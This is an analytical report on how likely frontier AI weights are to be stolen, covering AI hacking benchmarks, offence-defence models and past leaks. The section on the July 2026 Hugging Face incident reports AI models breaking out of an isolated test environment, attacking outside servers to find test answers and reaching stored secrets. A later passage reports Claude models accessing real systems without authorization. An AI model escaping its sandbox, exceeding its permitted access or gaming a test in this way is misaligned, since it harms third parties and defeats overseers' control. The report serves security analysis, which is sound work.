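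AI can increase attack capabilities most directly by replacing people. The 100 people in an OC4 operation work about 180,000 hours over a year. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 per hour, so 180,000 hours of its work would cost about $2 million. This is twice the budget of an OC3 group but a fifth of the budget of an OC4 operation. The calculation assumes that an hour of the model's work is equal to an hour of an expert's, which could be far off in either direction. Still, a syndicate that had such a model without its safeguards could buy a large fraction of the hacking labour of a state operation.

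Attackers already use AI for some of this work. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 and found that 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample includes only users Anthropic caught, and writing malware is a small part of a major operation.

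Cheap labour also lets attackers make more attempts. Runs like those on Zero Energy cost $168 each, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000. A group could spread these across a developer's suppliers, contractors and staff accounts. Repeating the same attack on the same target would probably achieve less, because copies of a model share its weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy every time, and might have failed in a few thousand more attempts too.

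Finally, AI could help attackers find zero-days. RAND lists a ready supply of zero-days as a separate attack vector, and building that supply normally takes many specialists or a lot of money. But states could benefit too. In 2025, the NCSC assessed it as highly likely that AI would improve the discovery and use of zero-days up to 2027 for skilled attackers who can adapt models or build their own.

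But much of what makes a state dangerous is its resources and access rather than its hacking skill. Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, 15 fall under human intelligence, physical access, or nontrivial access to data and networks, such as wiretaps and side channels. A model might help a spy choose which employee to approach, but someone still has to win that person's trust, pay them and protect them if they are caught. A model cannot tap an undersea cable or get a recruit hired into a data centre. A syndicate with excellent AI would still lack the state resources and long-established access behind OC4 and OC5 operations. AI might let an OC3 group carry out the software part of an OC4 operation, but not the other parts.

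Even that would be a serious problem for a company with SL3 security, because the syndicates that SL3 is meant to stop could then attack the company's software as effectively as a state agency can.

The strongest states already have experts and zero-days, so AI may add less to the quality of each operation, but it could let them run more operations at once. If AI let a state mount more OC5 operations each year, more of them might target weights, and the theft rate would rise.

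### Would the same skills be enough to steal weights?

AISI's ranges differ from a real attempt on a frontier developer in several ways.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | Theft of frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network | Able to reach internal systems, but with no login credentials | Usually outside, unless the attacker has an insider or a compromised supplier |
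| Route to the goal | Planted by the designers | None planted | Unknown |
| Automated defences | None | Protective software on the machines | Probably several layers |
| Security staff | None | None | Present |
| Result of an alert | Nothing | Nobody responds | May end the operation |
| Goal | Complete 32 steps | Recover one password hash | Find the weights and copy them out |

The absence of security staff is probably the most important difference. On Zero Energy, a model that set off hundreds of alerts would have got the same score as one that set off none. At a real company, each alert gives the defenders a chance to notice the intruder and cut off its access. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said the results are not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team". The defenders would also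 have to be fast, since the median run took less than a day. AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges, which should give a better idea of how much such defences help.

The models also had to recover only a 16-byte hash. Even if a thief could compress a terabyte of weights to a tenth of its size, the file would be billions of times larger than that, and none of these tests required moving so much data out unnoticed. Control of a research network is more useful for stealing algorithmic secrets than for stealing weights, because an administrator who can read a company's research documents and code may already have what a rival wants. Zero Energy is therefore a closer model of that kind of theft.

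It's harder to say how well protected the Zero Energy network was. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI wrote that the models had begun "from a position of assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI intends to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

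But real networks contain mistakes too. AISI's review missed the router error in a small network that specialists had spent months securing, and a large company's network has many more places where such errors could go unnoticed. Zero Energy also left out the employees an attacker could deceive and the outdated systems found in a real company. AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling", The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The models worked without human guidance, and AISI thought that better supporting software or a bigger budget might have improved their performance. The test was easier than a real theft in some respects and harder in others, so we can't derive a probability of losing the weights from its results.

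The NCSC's public statements in 2026 place the clearest danger with weakly protected organizations rather than strongly protected ones. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh responded to the Zero Energy results. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. But he did not take the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an earlier warning from the head of the NCSC that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure.

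A frontier developer is likely to have both hard and soft targets. The servers that hold its weights may be hard, while a supplier, an employee's home computer or a forgotten test system may be soft. An attacker could start with the soft targets and work towards the servers, so the NCSC's distinction is less reassuring for a developer than it first appears.

### Encrypted data

Developers encrypt weights and messages when they store them or send them between sites. Spies can copy the encrypted data now and keep it until someone finds a way to decrypt it, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". Until recently, people who worried about this were mostly thinking of quantum computers, which could break some widely used forms of encryption if engineers manage to build large enough ones.

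On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) added AI to its reasons for concern. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption systems in use today, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA called on operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger standards, and advised them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

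The NSA and two other US bodies said in a calmer joint statement that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, the security researcher Steve Povolny argued that the two statements address different questions. Well-implemented encryption may be safe today but fail while the data it protects is still sensitive. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the new weaknesses are, because neither the government nor the companies have described them. Anthropic had published a theoretical result about newer encryption methods two days earlier, but a US official said that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery.

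The danger quantum computers pose to encrypted weights depends on how the attacker obtained the copy. Quantum computers mainly threaten the methods two computers use to agree on a key when they connect. Stored files usually rely on another kind of encryption, which the known quantum attacks would weaken much less. An attacker who records weights as they travel between data centres may therefore have a better chance of eventually reading them than one who copies an encrypted disk. Recording them requires access to the right cables and storage for terabytes of data, which again favours states. Research messages are much smaller, so an attacker could record years of them at little cost, although many would be out of date by the time anyone could read them.

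A developer can strengthen its other defences as attackers improve, but it cannot improve the encryption on data that someone has already harvested. Upgrading the encryption now protects future copies, while the methods for decrypting stolen ones can only improve. A developer might also never learn that anyone had taken a copy, so even a long period without a known theft would not rule out that a rival is holding weights it cannot yet read.

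## Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

Attackers and defenders can use the same models. A model that can help an attacker find a flaw in a developer's network can also help the developer find it, and once the developer fixes it, nobody can exploit it. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt premise 4, that defence improves more slowly than attack. If this reasoning is right, the growth in models' hacking skill that AISI measured could eventually make weights safer.

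*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests asking whether and how AI shifts the balance between attackers and defenders. It argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way.

### Why more skill on both sides could favour defence

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more. They use the example of a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so doubling spending to finish the wall gives much more than twice the protection.

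Their software model works in a similar way. A system contains N flaws, and both sides search for them at random. A is the attacker's search effort and D is the defender's, in units that each find one flaw on average. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. The expected number is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share the defender has missed. The minimums are there because nobody can find more than N flaws.

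Suppose there are ten flaws and each side finds two. The defender has an 80 per cent chance of missing each flaw the attacker finds, so the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. The table shows this average for other levels of effort, along with the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
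| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker mostly benefits at first, because two sides that each find a few flaws will rarely find the same ones. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further effort by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. If the defender has fixed eight of ten flaws, even an attacker with an unlimited budget can exploit only the other two.

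The right-hand column is less encouraging for anyone guarding weights. If a single flaw is enough to reach them, a defender that finds nine out of ten flaws has gained almost nothing. But serious attacks often need several flaws. Stuxnet, for example, used four zero-days in Windows. An incomplete search can therefore help a lot when a system has several independent layers. In the earlier example of 20 four-step paths, cutting the attacker's chance of success at each step from 50 to 20 per cent would reduce the overall chance from 72 to about 3 per cent.

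The model rests on three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, discoveries rise in proportion to effort, and no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed the first two and found that the pattern still held. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. The third assumption matters most here. They acknowledge its importance when they discuss automated tools, which would decisively favour defence if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones arrived. In War on the Rocks, they make a stronger claim about the long run, that the defender will eventually discover every flaw and leave the attacker nothing, but this holds only for a system that stops changing.

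### Do flaws run out?

Well before AI could find software flaws, people argued about whether finding them helps defenders more than attackers. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, notes that when someone publishes a flaw together with its fix, every attacker learns about it, while many users take months to install the fix. Publishing therefore does more good than harm only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. That is more likely if software contains a limited number of flaws and the supply is shrinking as people find them.

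Rescorla looked for signs of this in 1,678 entries for widely used programs in ICAT, a US government index of known flaws. If the stock of flaws were running down, people should have found fewer in a given program as it aged. He saw no clear decline in any of the four products he examined individually, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. He then pooled all the data in a way he knew would exaggerate depletion. Even this suggested that half the flaws would remain after about three years (he gives both 2.5 and 3.5), and he could not rule out that there was no depletion. Severe flaws did not disappear any faster than minor ones.

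The main weakness of this evidence is that Rescorla could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws. If more people searched each year, discoveries could stay steady even as the number of remaining flaws fell. His case against publishing flaws also has little force for a developer that finds flaws in its own internal code, because it can fix them without telling anyone. He notes that such private fixes might change the result.

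Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) reached a different answer with better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. The study dated each flaw using OpenBSD's complete public record of code changes. People reported 140 flaws over seven and a half years, including 87 that had been there from the start of the study. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

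According to a statistical model that fitted the data, people had found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws by the end of the study, which would leave about 40. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, OpenBSD had passed the halfway point for its original code. But this took years, even though the developers had already audited the code extensively before the study began. Half of the original flaws that people reported had lasted at least 2.6 years. Later versions introduced the other 53 flaws in the study.

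The decline in OpenBSD seems to have continued. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox web browser between 2011 and 2020. It concluded that both products had become more secure and that the number of flaws remaining in each was falling. Firefox is the more useful comparison for an AI company because it changed quickly, going from version 4 to version 75 in that period. A fast-changing product can apparently lose flaws faster than it gains them, although Firefox still had almost ten times as many flaws per line of code as OpenBSD.

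All three studies counted reported flaws. A weight thief would rely on unreported ones, and the best evidence about those comes from RAND's 2017 study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. RAND obtained data on more than 200 of these flaws, known as zero-days, from a group that researches them. They lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017). A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The researchers could not predict which would last. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe flaws and flaws in more widely available programs were no more likely to disappear early.

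RAND also estimated how often other people find the same flaws. According to CyberScoop, others had found 0.87 per cent of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and only 40 per cent after 14 years, the longest period in the data. These numbers suggest that attackers could keep a collection of zero-days for years with little risk of losing it.

In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a representative of Exodus, which supplies zero-days to customers including law enforcement, gave shorter lifespans than RAND's, with an average closer to one year and a maximum of three. He also said that patching and disclosure had increased in the previous five years or so, which could explain part of the difference, since RAND's data went back to 2002. Lillian Ablon, who co-wrote the RAND study, noted in *Bug Collisions Meet Government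 Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) that public research on zero-days was sparse. RAND's figure came from one group's collection and Exodus's from its own experience, so neither is necessarily typical.

### A dangerous middle period

RAND's overlap figure roughly indicates where defenders stood on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve before AI tools became useful. If defenders find 5.7 per cent of a system's flaws each year and both sides then double their search ability, the attacker finds twice as many flaws, and the defender still misses almost 89 per cent of them. The attacker therefore has about 88 per cent more usable flaws than before.

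In this model, when both sides become twice as good at finding flaws, the defender benefits only if it was already finding more than a third of them. If the defender starts at 5.7 per cent, both sides would have to become more than 16 times as good, or about four doublings, before the attacker was worse off than at the beginning. At the pace of AISI's cyber time horizon, four doublings take a little over a year and a half, but the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the number of flaws found, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast. A defender that starts out finding a larger share of the flaws, as OpenBSD's developers did, would benefit much sooner.

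If something like this is right, the theft rate would rise and then fall. People who predict that AI will favour attackers and people who predict that it will favour defenders could both be right, about different years. For most kinds of cybercrime, a few bad years followed by lasting improvement would be tolerable. It would be worse for weights, because thieves would keep any they stole in the bad years, though the developer's later models might still benefit from the improvement.

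### Does new code replace the flaws that defenders fix?

Real systems never stop changing, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* lists several ways this creates new weaknesses: companies add features, suppliers update the underlying code, new employees join, and even a security fix can introduce another flaw.

The number of open flaws therefore depends on how many are added each year and how long each lasts. If a system gains 20 new flaws a year and each lasts 6.9 years on average, it will settle at about 138 open flaws. If each lasts one year, as the Exodus estimate suggests, it will settle at about 20. If AI tools let a company write so much more code that it introduced three times as many flaws, but also cut the average life of a flaw to a quarter, the number of open flaws would fall from 138 to about 104. If the tools only halved the average life, the number would rise to 207.

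It is unclear how much adding code increases the number of new flaws. Ozment and Schechter compared eight versions of OpenBSD and found no statistically significant link between the amount of code changed in a version and the number of flaws it introduced, though eight versions are too few to rule one out. Version 2.4 changed only about 420,000 lines but brought 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with fewer than nine per million for the original code. Some of that new code handled encryption, and it may have contained more flaws or attracted more people looking for them. Shi and colleagues also found that newer code was not necessarily safer, even though the two products they studied improved overall. Apparently they improved because developers removed old flaws, not because they learned to avoid new ones.

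AI could change this in either direction. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* quotes the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expected AI to bring "a larger number of more complex products to defend" but thought it might also help people design products with fewer weaknesses. One proposal is to have AI rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a program from reading or writing parts of memory that it shouldn't touch. Mistakes in managing memory were common in both OpenBSD and Firefox, so a rewrite could remove many flaws that nobody had found individually. Another proposal is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Both proposals would help only defenders, whereas a better tool for finding flaws helps attackers too. But a proof covers only what the specification describes, and someone has to write the specification correctly.

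Defenders can also use AI to search new code for flaws before anyone runs it. Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used piece of database software, and it was fixed before the flawed version reached the public. If developers could do this reliably, a larger volume of code would add much less risk, because few of its flaws would reach a working system.

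### The developer's head start

Unlike any other defender, an AI developer gets its newest model before its customers, its competitors or any thief. It can run the model against its own systems for weeks or months before release. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, so a criminal group that depends on them would be searching for vulnerabilities with a weaker model than the developer's.

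If the attacker finds three flaws in the ten-flaw example, it is left with an average of 2.1 usable flaws when the defender also finds three, and 1.2 when the defender finds six. The defender may do better still if it searches its network with a model and fixes what it finds before an attacker uses the same model, because two copies of one model will probably notice many of the same flaws. In the extreme case, where both sides find the same five flaws, the attacker has no usable flaws, compared with an average of 2.5 if they had searched independently.

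There are early signs that AI tools find the same flaws as other searchers more often than the specialists in RAND's study did. In 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security tool reportedly identified the patterns behind four of the six flaws that the maintainers of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program, went on to fix. That two-thirds share is far above RAND's 5.7 per cent in a year, but the figures are not really comparable, because several people were examining this one program at about the same time. The comparison also leaves out flaws that nobody reported, which are the ones an attacker would want.

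Running its model first gives the developer less of a head start against a strong state. The state may train its own model, employ people who look in places that models overlook, and hold zero-days that it found years ago. It may therefore know of flaws that the developer's model cannot find, and those flaws stay open however early the developer starts searching.

The developer also has to act on the results. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes "leading-edge" organizations, mostly large technology companies, which take cyber risk seriously and can change their systems quickly. Some treat even their own staff and internal machines as untrusted, and some pay researchers to find zero-days in other companies' software. In the paper's scenario, teams of AI agents check all the software such a company relies on and fix flaws before the code goes into use. A frontier developer has the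 engineers and models to work this way. It can rewrite its own tools and doesn't need to wait for a supplier to admit a flaw exists.

But other features of AI development make the job harder. Researchers constantly change training code, often for experiments they will soon abandon, so a week-long security review may be out of date by the time it ends. The developer also depends on poorly secured machine-learning software from outside. It can fix its own copy, but must then either maintain that copy or persuade the project to adopt the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where other users are vulnerable.

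Defending a network with AI requires giving the AI access to it. A model needs to read the source code to find flaws, and it needs permission to change the code to fix them. An attacker who can plant misleading text in a document or a piece of outside code might be able to steer the model, which is why RAND's list includes prompts that cause code to run. The developer can limit what each copy of the model may do and require a person to approve its changes, but each approval slows the repair. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may also overlook its own mistakes.

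### Finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that once a defender finds a flaw, attackers can't use it. In practice, attackers can use it until the fix is installed. Shi and colleagues divide the life of a flaw into stages: it enters the software, someone discovers it, the vendor publishes a fix, and each user installs that fix. A flaw can therefore stay open in one company for years after another has fixed it. AI can speed up finding flaws and writing fixes, but many organizations are slow to install the fixes.

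*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about these organizations, which it calls "trailing-edge". It cites a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. Such companies have often escaped serious attack because skilled hackers were scarce and hacking carried a risk of arrest. The paper argues that AI will remove much of this protection by making each attack cheaper, so that targets never worth a skilled person's time become worth attacking. On this view, a theory of how offence and defence scale together is of little use for assessing a company that doesn't invest in defence at all.

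Delays in installing updates matter more as attackers get faster. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers were already working backwards from fixes. The specialists in RAND's 2017 study took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack, so a company that took two weeks to install updates would often have been in time. If AI cuts that to one day, the same company is exposed for 13 days after every fix. The paper therefore warns slower companies that catching up with today's best defenders will not be enough.

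A frontier developer should be able to install urgent fixes much faster than this on the servers that hold its weights. Many of its suppliers, contractors and data-centre partners probably can't. They may also be too small to get early access to the best models or to employ anyone who could use them. The developer's exposure therefore depends partly on how quickly they patch their own systems.

The paper also reports that companies tend to increase their security spending sharply after a successful attack. Waiting for an attack is expensive for a retailer that loses customer records. If an AI developer waited until its weights were stolen, the added spending would come too late to keep those weights from the attacker.

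### Routes that patching does not close

Finding software flaws more effectively does little against many of the attack vectors on RAND's list. An insider who has permission to read the weights can copy them without exploiting any software flaw, unless the system limits what authorized people can do. Someone who threatens an engineer's family can use the engineer's access, and no software update makes the threat less effective. A supplier can tamper with a chip or a network card before it reaches the data centre. Software can work around some hardware faults, but it can't remove a hidden component. An attacker with physical access to the machines may be able to bypass the software.

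These routes may not follow the offensive-then-defensive pattern either. Garfinkel and Dafoe explain the pattern partly by defenders being able to cover every possible point of attack, which they doubt is possible in missile defence. If each incoming missile has a fixed chance of getting through, doubling both the attacking and the defending missiles doubles the number of hits. They left attacks that deceive people for future work, but recruiting insiders looks more like the missile case than the software one. If an attacker approaches 100 employees and each approach has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent. With 200 employees and the same protection for each, it is 87 per cent. Real recruiters could not make this many approaches without someone reporting them, and this important defence has no equivalent in the missile case.

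These routes limit the benefit of patching. If software flaws accounted for half of the earlier theft rate of 0.31 per year, a share chosen purely for illustration, eliminating them all would raise the chance of keeping the weights for two years from 54 to 73 per cent, and for five years from 21 to 46 per cent. This is a large improvement, but theft within five years would still be more likely than not. The real gain could be smaller, since an attacker that can no longer get in through software may spend its money on bribery instead. Designs that keep the weights safe even when software is flawed could lower the rate further, but they would also have to guard against attacks through people and hardware.

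AI might reduce the danger from insiders indirectly, by doing work that now requires people to have access to the weights. In Nevo's example, cutting the number of people who can read the weights from 50 to ten would raise the chance that nobody leaks them from 36 to 82 per cent. But the developer would have to give some of that access to the models that replaced the other 40, and be confident that nobody could manipulate those models into copying the weights.

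## What have thefts and security assessments shown so far?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no publicly confirmed theft of closed weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have been reported in the year since. In December 2026, newspapers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to foreign states. The Greek business site Newmoney pointed out that the underlying assessments rated the companies' resilience and did not find that anyone had stolen a model.

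How reassuring this is depends on how many thefts we should expect to have heard about by now.

### How much does a record of zero prove?

Suppose five developers each guarded a closed frontier model for three years with no known theft, for a total of 15 developer-years. If the theft rate is h per developer per year, the chance of no thefts in n developer-years is exp(−hn). This falls below 5 per cent once hn exceeds about 3, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. For 15 developer-years, the bound is 0.2 thefts per developer per year.

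That is still a high rate. A developer facing it would have a 37 per cent chance of going five years without a theft, and the five developers together would average one theft a year. We would also expect to see the same record if the true rate were one in a thousand.

The bound gets weaker if some thefts never become public. If only a fraction q of them do, it rises to 3/(qn):

| Share of thefts that become public | Upper bound on the yearly theft rate | Chance of keeping the weights for five years at that rate |
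|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 37% |
| Half | 0.4 | 14% |
| A quarter | 0.8 | 2% |
| A tenth | 2.0 | Almost 0% |

The bound also depends on how long thefts take to come to light. If the delay is typically 18 months, we know almost nothing yet about thefts in the second half of the three years, and the bound doubles to 0.4 even if every theft eventually becomes public.

The calculation also treats the developers as independent, although they share suppliers and a single operation could reach several of them, and it assumes a constant theft rate, although the weights of 2023 were worth much less to a thief than those of 2025. The last of the three years contributes only five developer-years, and the bound for that year alone is 0.6. The theft rate could therefore have risen steeply without any known thefts.

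The absence of publicly known thefts suggests that either the strongest states have not constantly attacked all five developers, or they have succeeded without the public finding out. Even at the top security level on Dean's scale, constant attack by these states implies 0.31 thefts per year. Over 15 developer-years, that would mean between four and five thefts, with about a 1 per cent chance of none. No developer claims to have defences that good, so a constant effort against all five should have succeeded even more often. Either way, the record is a poor guide to what would happen if a state made stealing weights a top priority next year.

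### Leaks, insiders and contractors

Two well-known sets of weights leaked through people who had received them legitimately. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and someone posted them on a public message board within about a week. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong model of unknown origin to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, which an employee of an early customer had leaked.

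We can't learn much from either case about how well a developer can guard weights on its own servers, because both companies had given out copies. The cases do show that a developer that shares its weights controls them only as well as the least careful recipient does. This still matters for any developer that installs its models on other organizations' machines.

The best-documented theft of secrets from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres. Google discovered the extent of the copying only after it learned, at the end of 2023, that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He needed no special hacking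 skill, because he already had access to much of what he took, and documents are small enough to copy without attracting attention.

Outsiders have also obtained research secrets. In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The intruder took details about the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees about the breach that April but did not inform the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual and had taken no customer data. *The New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024.

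Some AI companies have exposed sensitive information without being attacked. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet that contained secret keys and users' chats. Anthropic has accidentally published some of its source code and product plans.

In 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They used Claude Mythos Preview without authorization, though Anthropic had offered it to only a few organizations. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the problem in April from an outside tip and shut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody obtained weights or customer data.

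Anthropic could revoke the key, which would not have been possible with stolen weights. The case still counts against the company's defences, because the weak point was at a supplier and Anthropic had not found it through its own monitoring.

Officials may also know of cases that the public does not. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI advises the US government, spent a year studying data-centre security and spoke to national security officials and data-centre operators. They say they learned of an attack on the AI data centre of a leading US technology company in which the attackers stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. They did not name the company or specify what the attackers took. The account is second-hand and the stolen property may not have included weights, but it is a reason to take the lower rows of the table seriously.

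### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking problems, with their refusals reduced for the test. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* quotes OpenAI's description of the environment as "highly isolated". The models were allowed one narrow connection, for installing software through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the open internet. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers and broke in to look for them.

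The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Secrets are usually things like passwords and access keys, which an intruder can use to get further into a network.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Deirdre Mulligan, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that OpenAI had not built an adequate test environment (Conger, *Autonomous Threat*). OpenAI said it was tightening its controls "at the cost of research velocity" until it had fixed the flaws.

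The models were looking for test answers, and OpenAI may guard the servers that hold its weights much more strictly than a test environment. Unlike an outside attacker, the models also began inside OpenAI's network with plenty of computing power. But servers that hold weights also need some connections to receive software and answer customers, and each connection depends on software that may contain an unknown flaw. The incident also shows that a developer can sincerely describe a system as highly isolated and be wrong, and most of what outsiders know about the protection of weights comes from developers' own descriptions.

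Anthropic then checked its own tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. A mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

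The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and the office of US Rep. Casar wrote to the company that it saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a wider search of those transcripts found another incident, from January, but only in August. Anthropic had complete records of what its models had done, whereas a spy who had copied weights would try to leave no records.

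### How the cases came to light

| Case | What got out | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre designs | The engineer's appearance before investors | About 19 months from the first copying |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Discussions of its technology | A newspaper report | More than a year until the public knew |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Someone posted them online | None |
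| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Someone posted them online | Days |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Users' chats and secret keys | Outside researchers found the open database | Unknown |
| Anthropic's contractors, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | An outside tip | Several weeks |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | The victim detected the attack | Days |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Access to other organizations' systems | A review that followed OpenAI's announcement | About three to seven months |

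Most of these cases became public because of someone outside the developer, and both leaks of weights became public because the person responsible published the files. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, since publishing them would give the model to its rivals and warn the victim. A table like this is therefore least likely to include thefts by states, which worry governments most.

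An undetected theft might be discovered later. A defector could reveal it, an allied intelligence agency could find the stolen files, or a rival's model might give answers that only the stolen model would give. But these discoveries take time, and the public might not hear about them.

### What other well-guarded secrets can tell us

Because AI developers have such a short history, people on both sides of the argument turn to older cases. Pessimists often mention three:

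- **The Manhattan Project.** The United States developed the first atomic bomb in guarded towns, with censored mail and strict limits on who could know what. The Soviet Union nevertheless recruited several people who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, and its first bomb, in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design.
- **The US personnel office.** In 2014, the Office of Personnel Management found an intruder in its network, watched it for two months and then expelled it. It had missed a second intruder, who went on to copy millions of background investigation files. The office discovered that theft in April 2015.
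- **The National Security Agency.** In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. Criminals and states built one of them into the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. The public still does not know how the tools got out.

The personnel office is the weakest evidence of the three, because its inspector general had criticized its security for years. The other two show that an attacker can succeed against defenders with money, legal powers and a strong culture of secrecy. They also show how long a theft can stay hidden. US codebreakers identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet source in 1949, four years after he had passed on the bomb's design. The public learned about Theodore Hall, another source at Los Alamos, only in the 1990s, and about Oscar Seborer in 2019. Someone judging the Manhattan Project's security in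 1946 by the confirmed thefts of its bomb design would have rated it very highly.

The optimists use the same examples as Brundage, nuclear weapons and the most important cryptographic keys. The upper-bound calculation shows that these examples differ a lot in strength. The five oldest nuclear powers have held weapons for about 360 years in total, and nobody is publicly known to have stolen a complete one. That implies a theft rate below about 0.8 per cent per country per year, a far lower limit than any we could infer for AI developers. A bomb is also hard to steal secretly, because the owner can count the rest.

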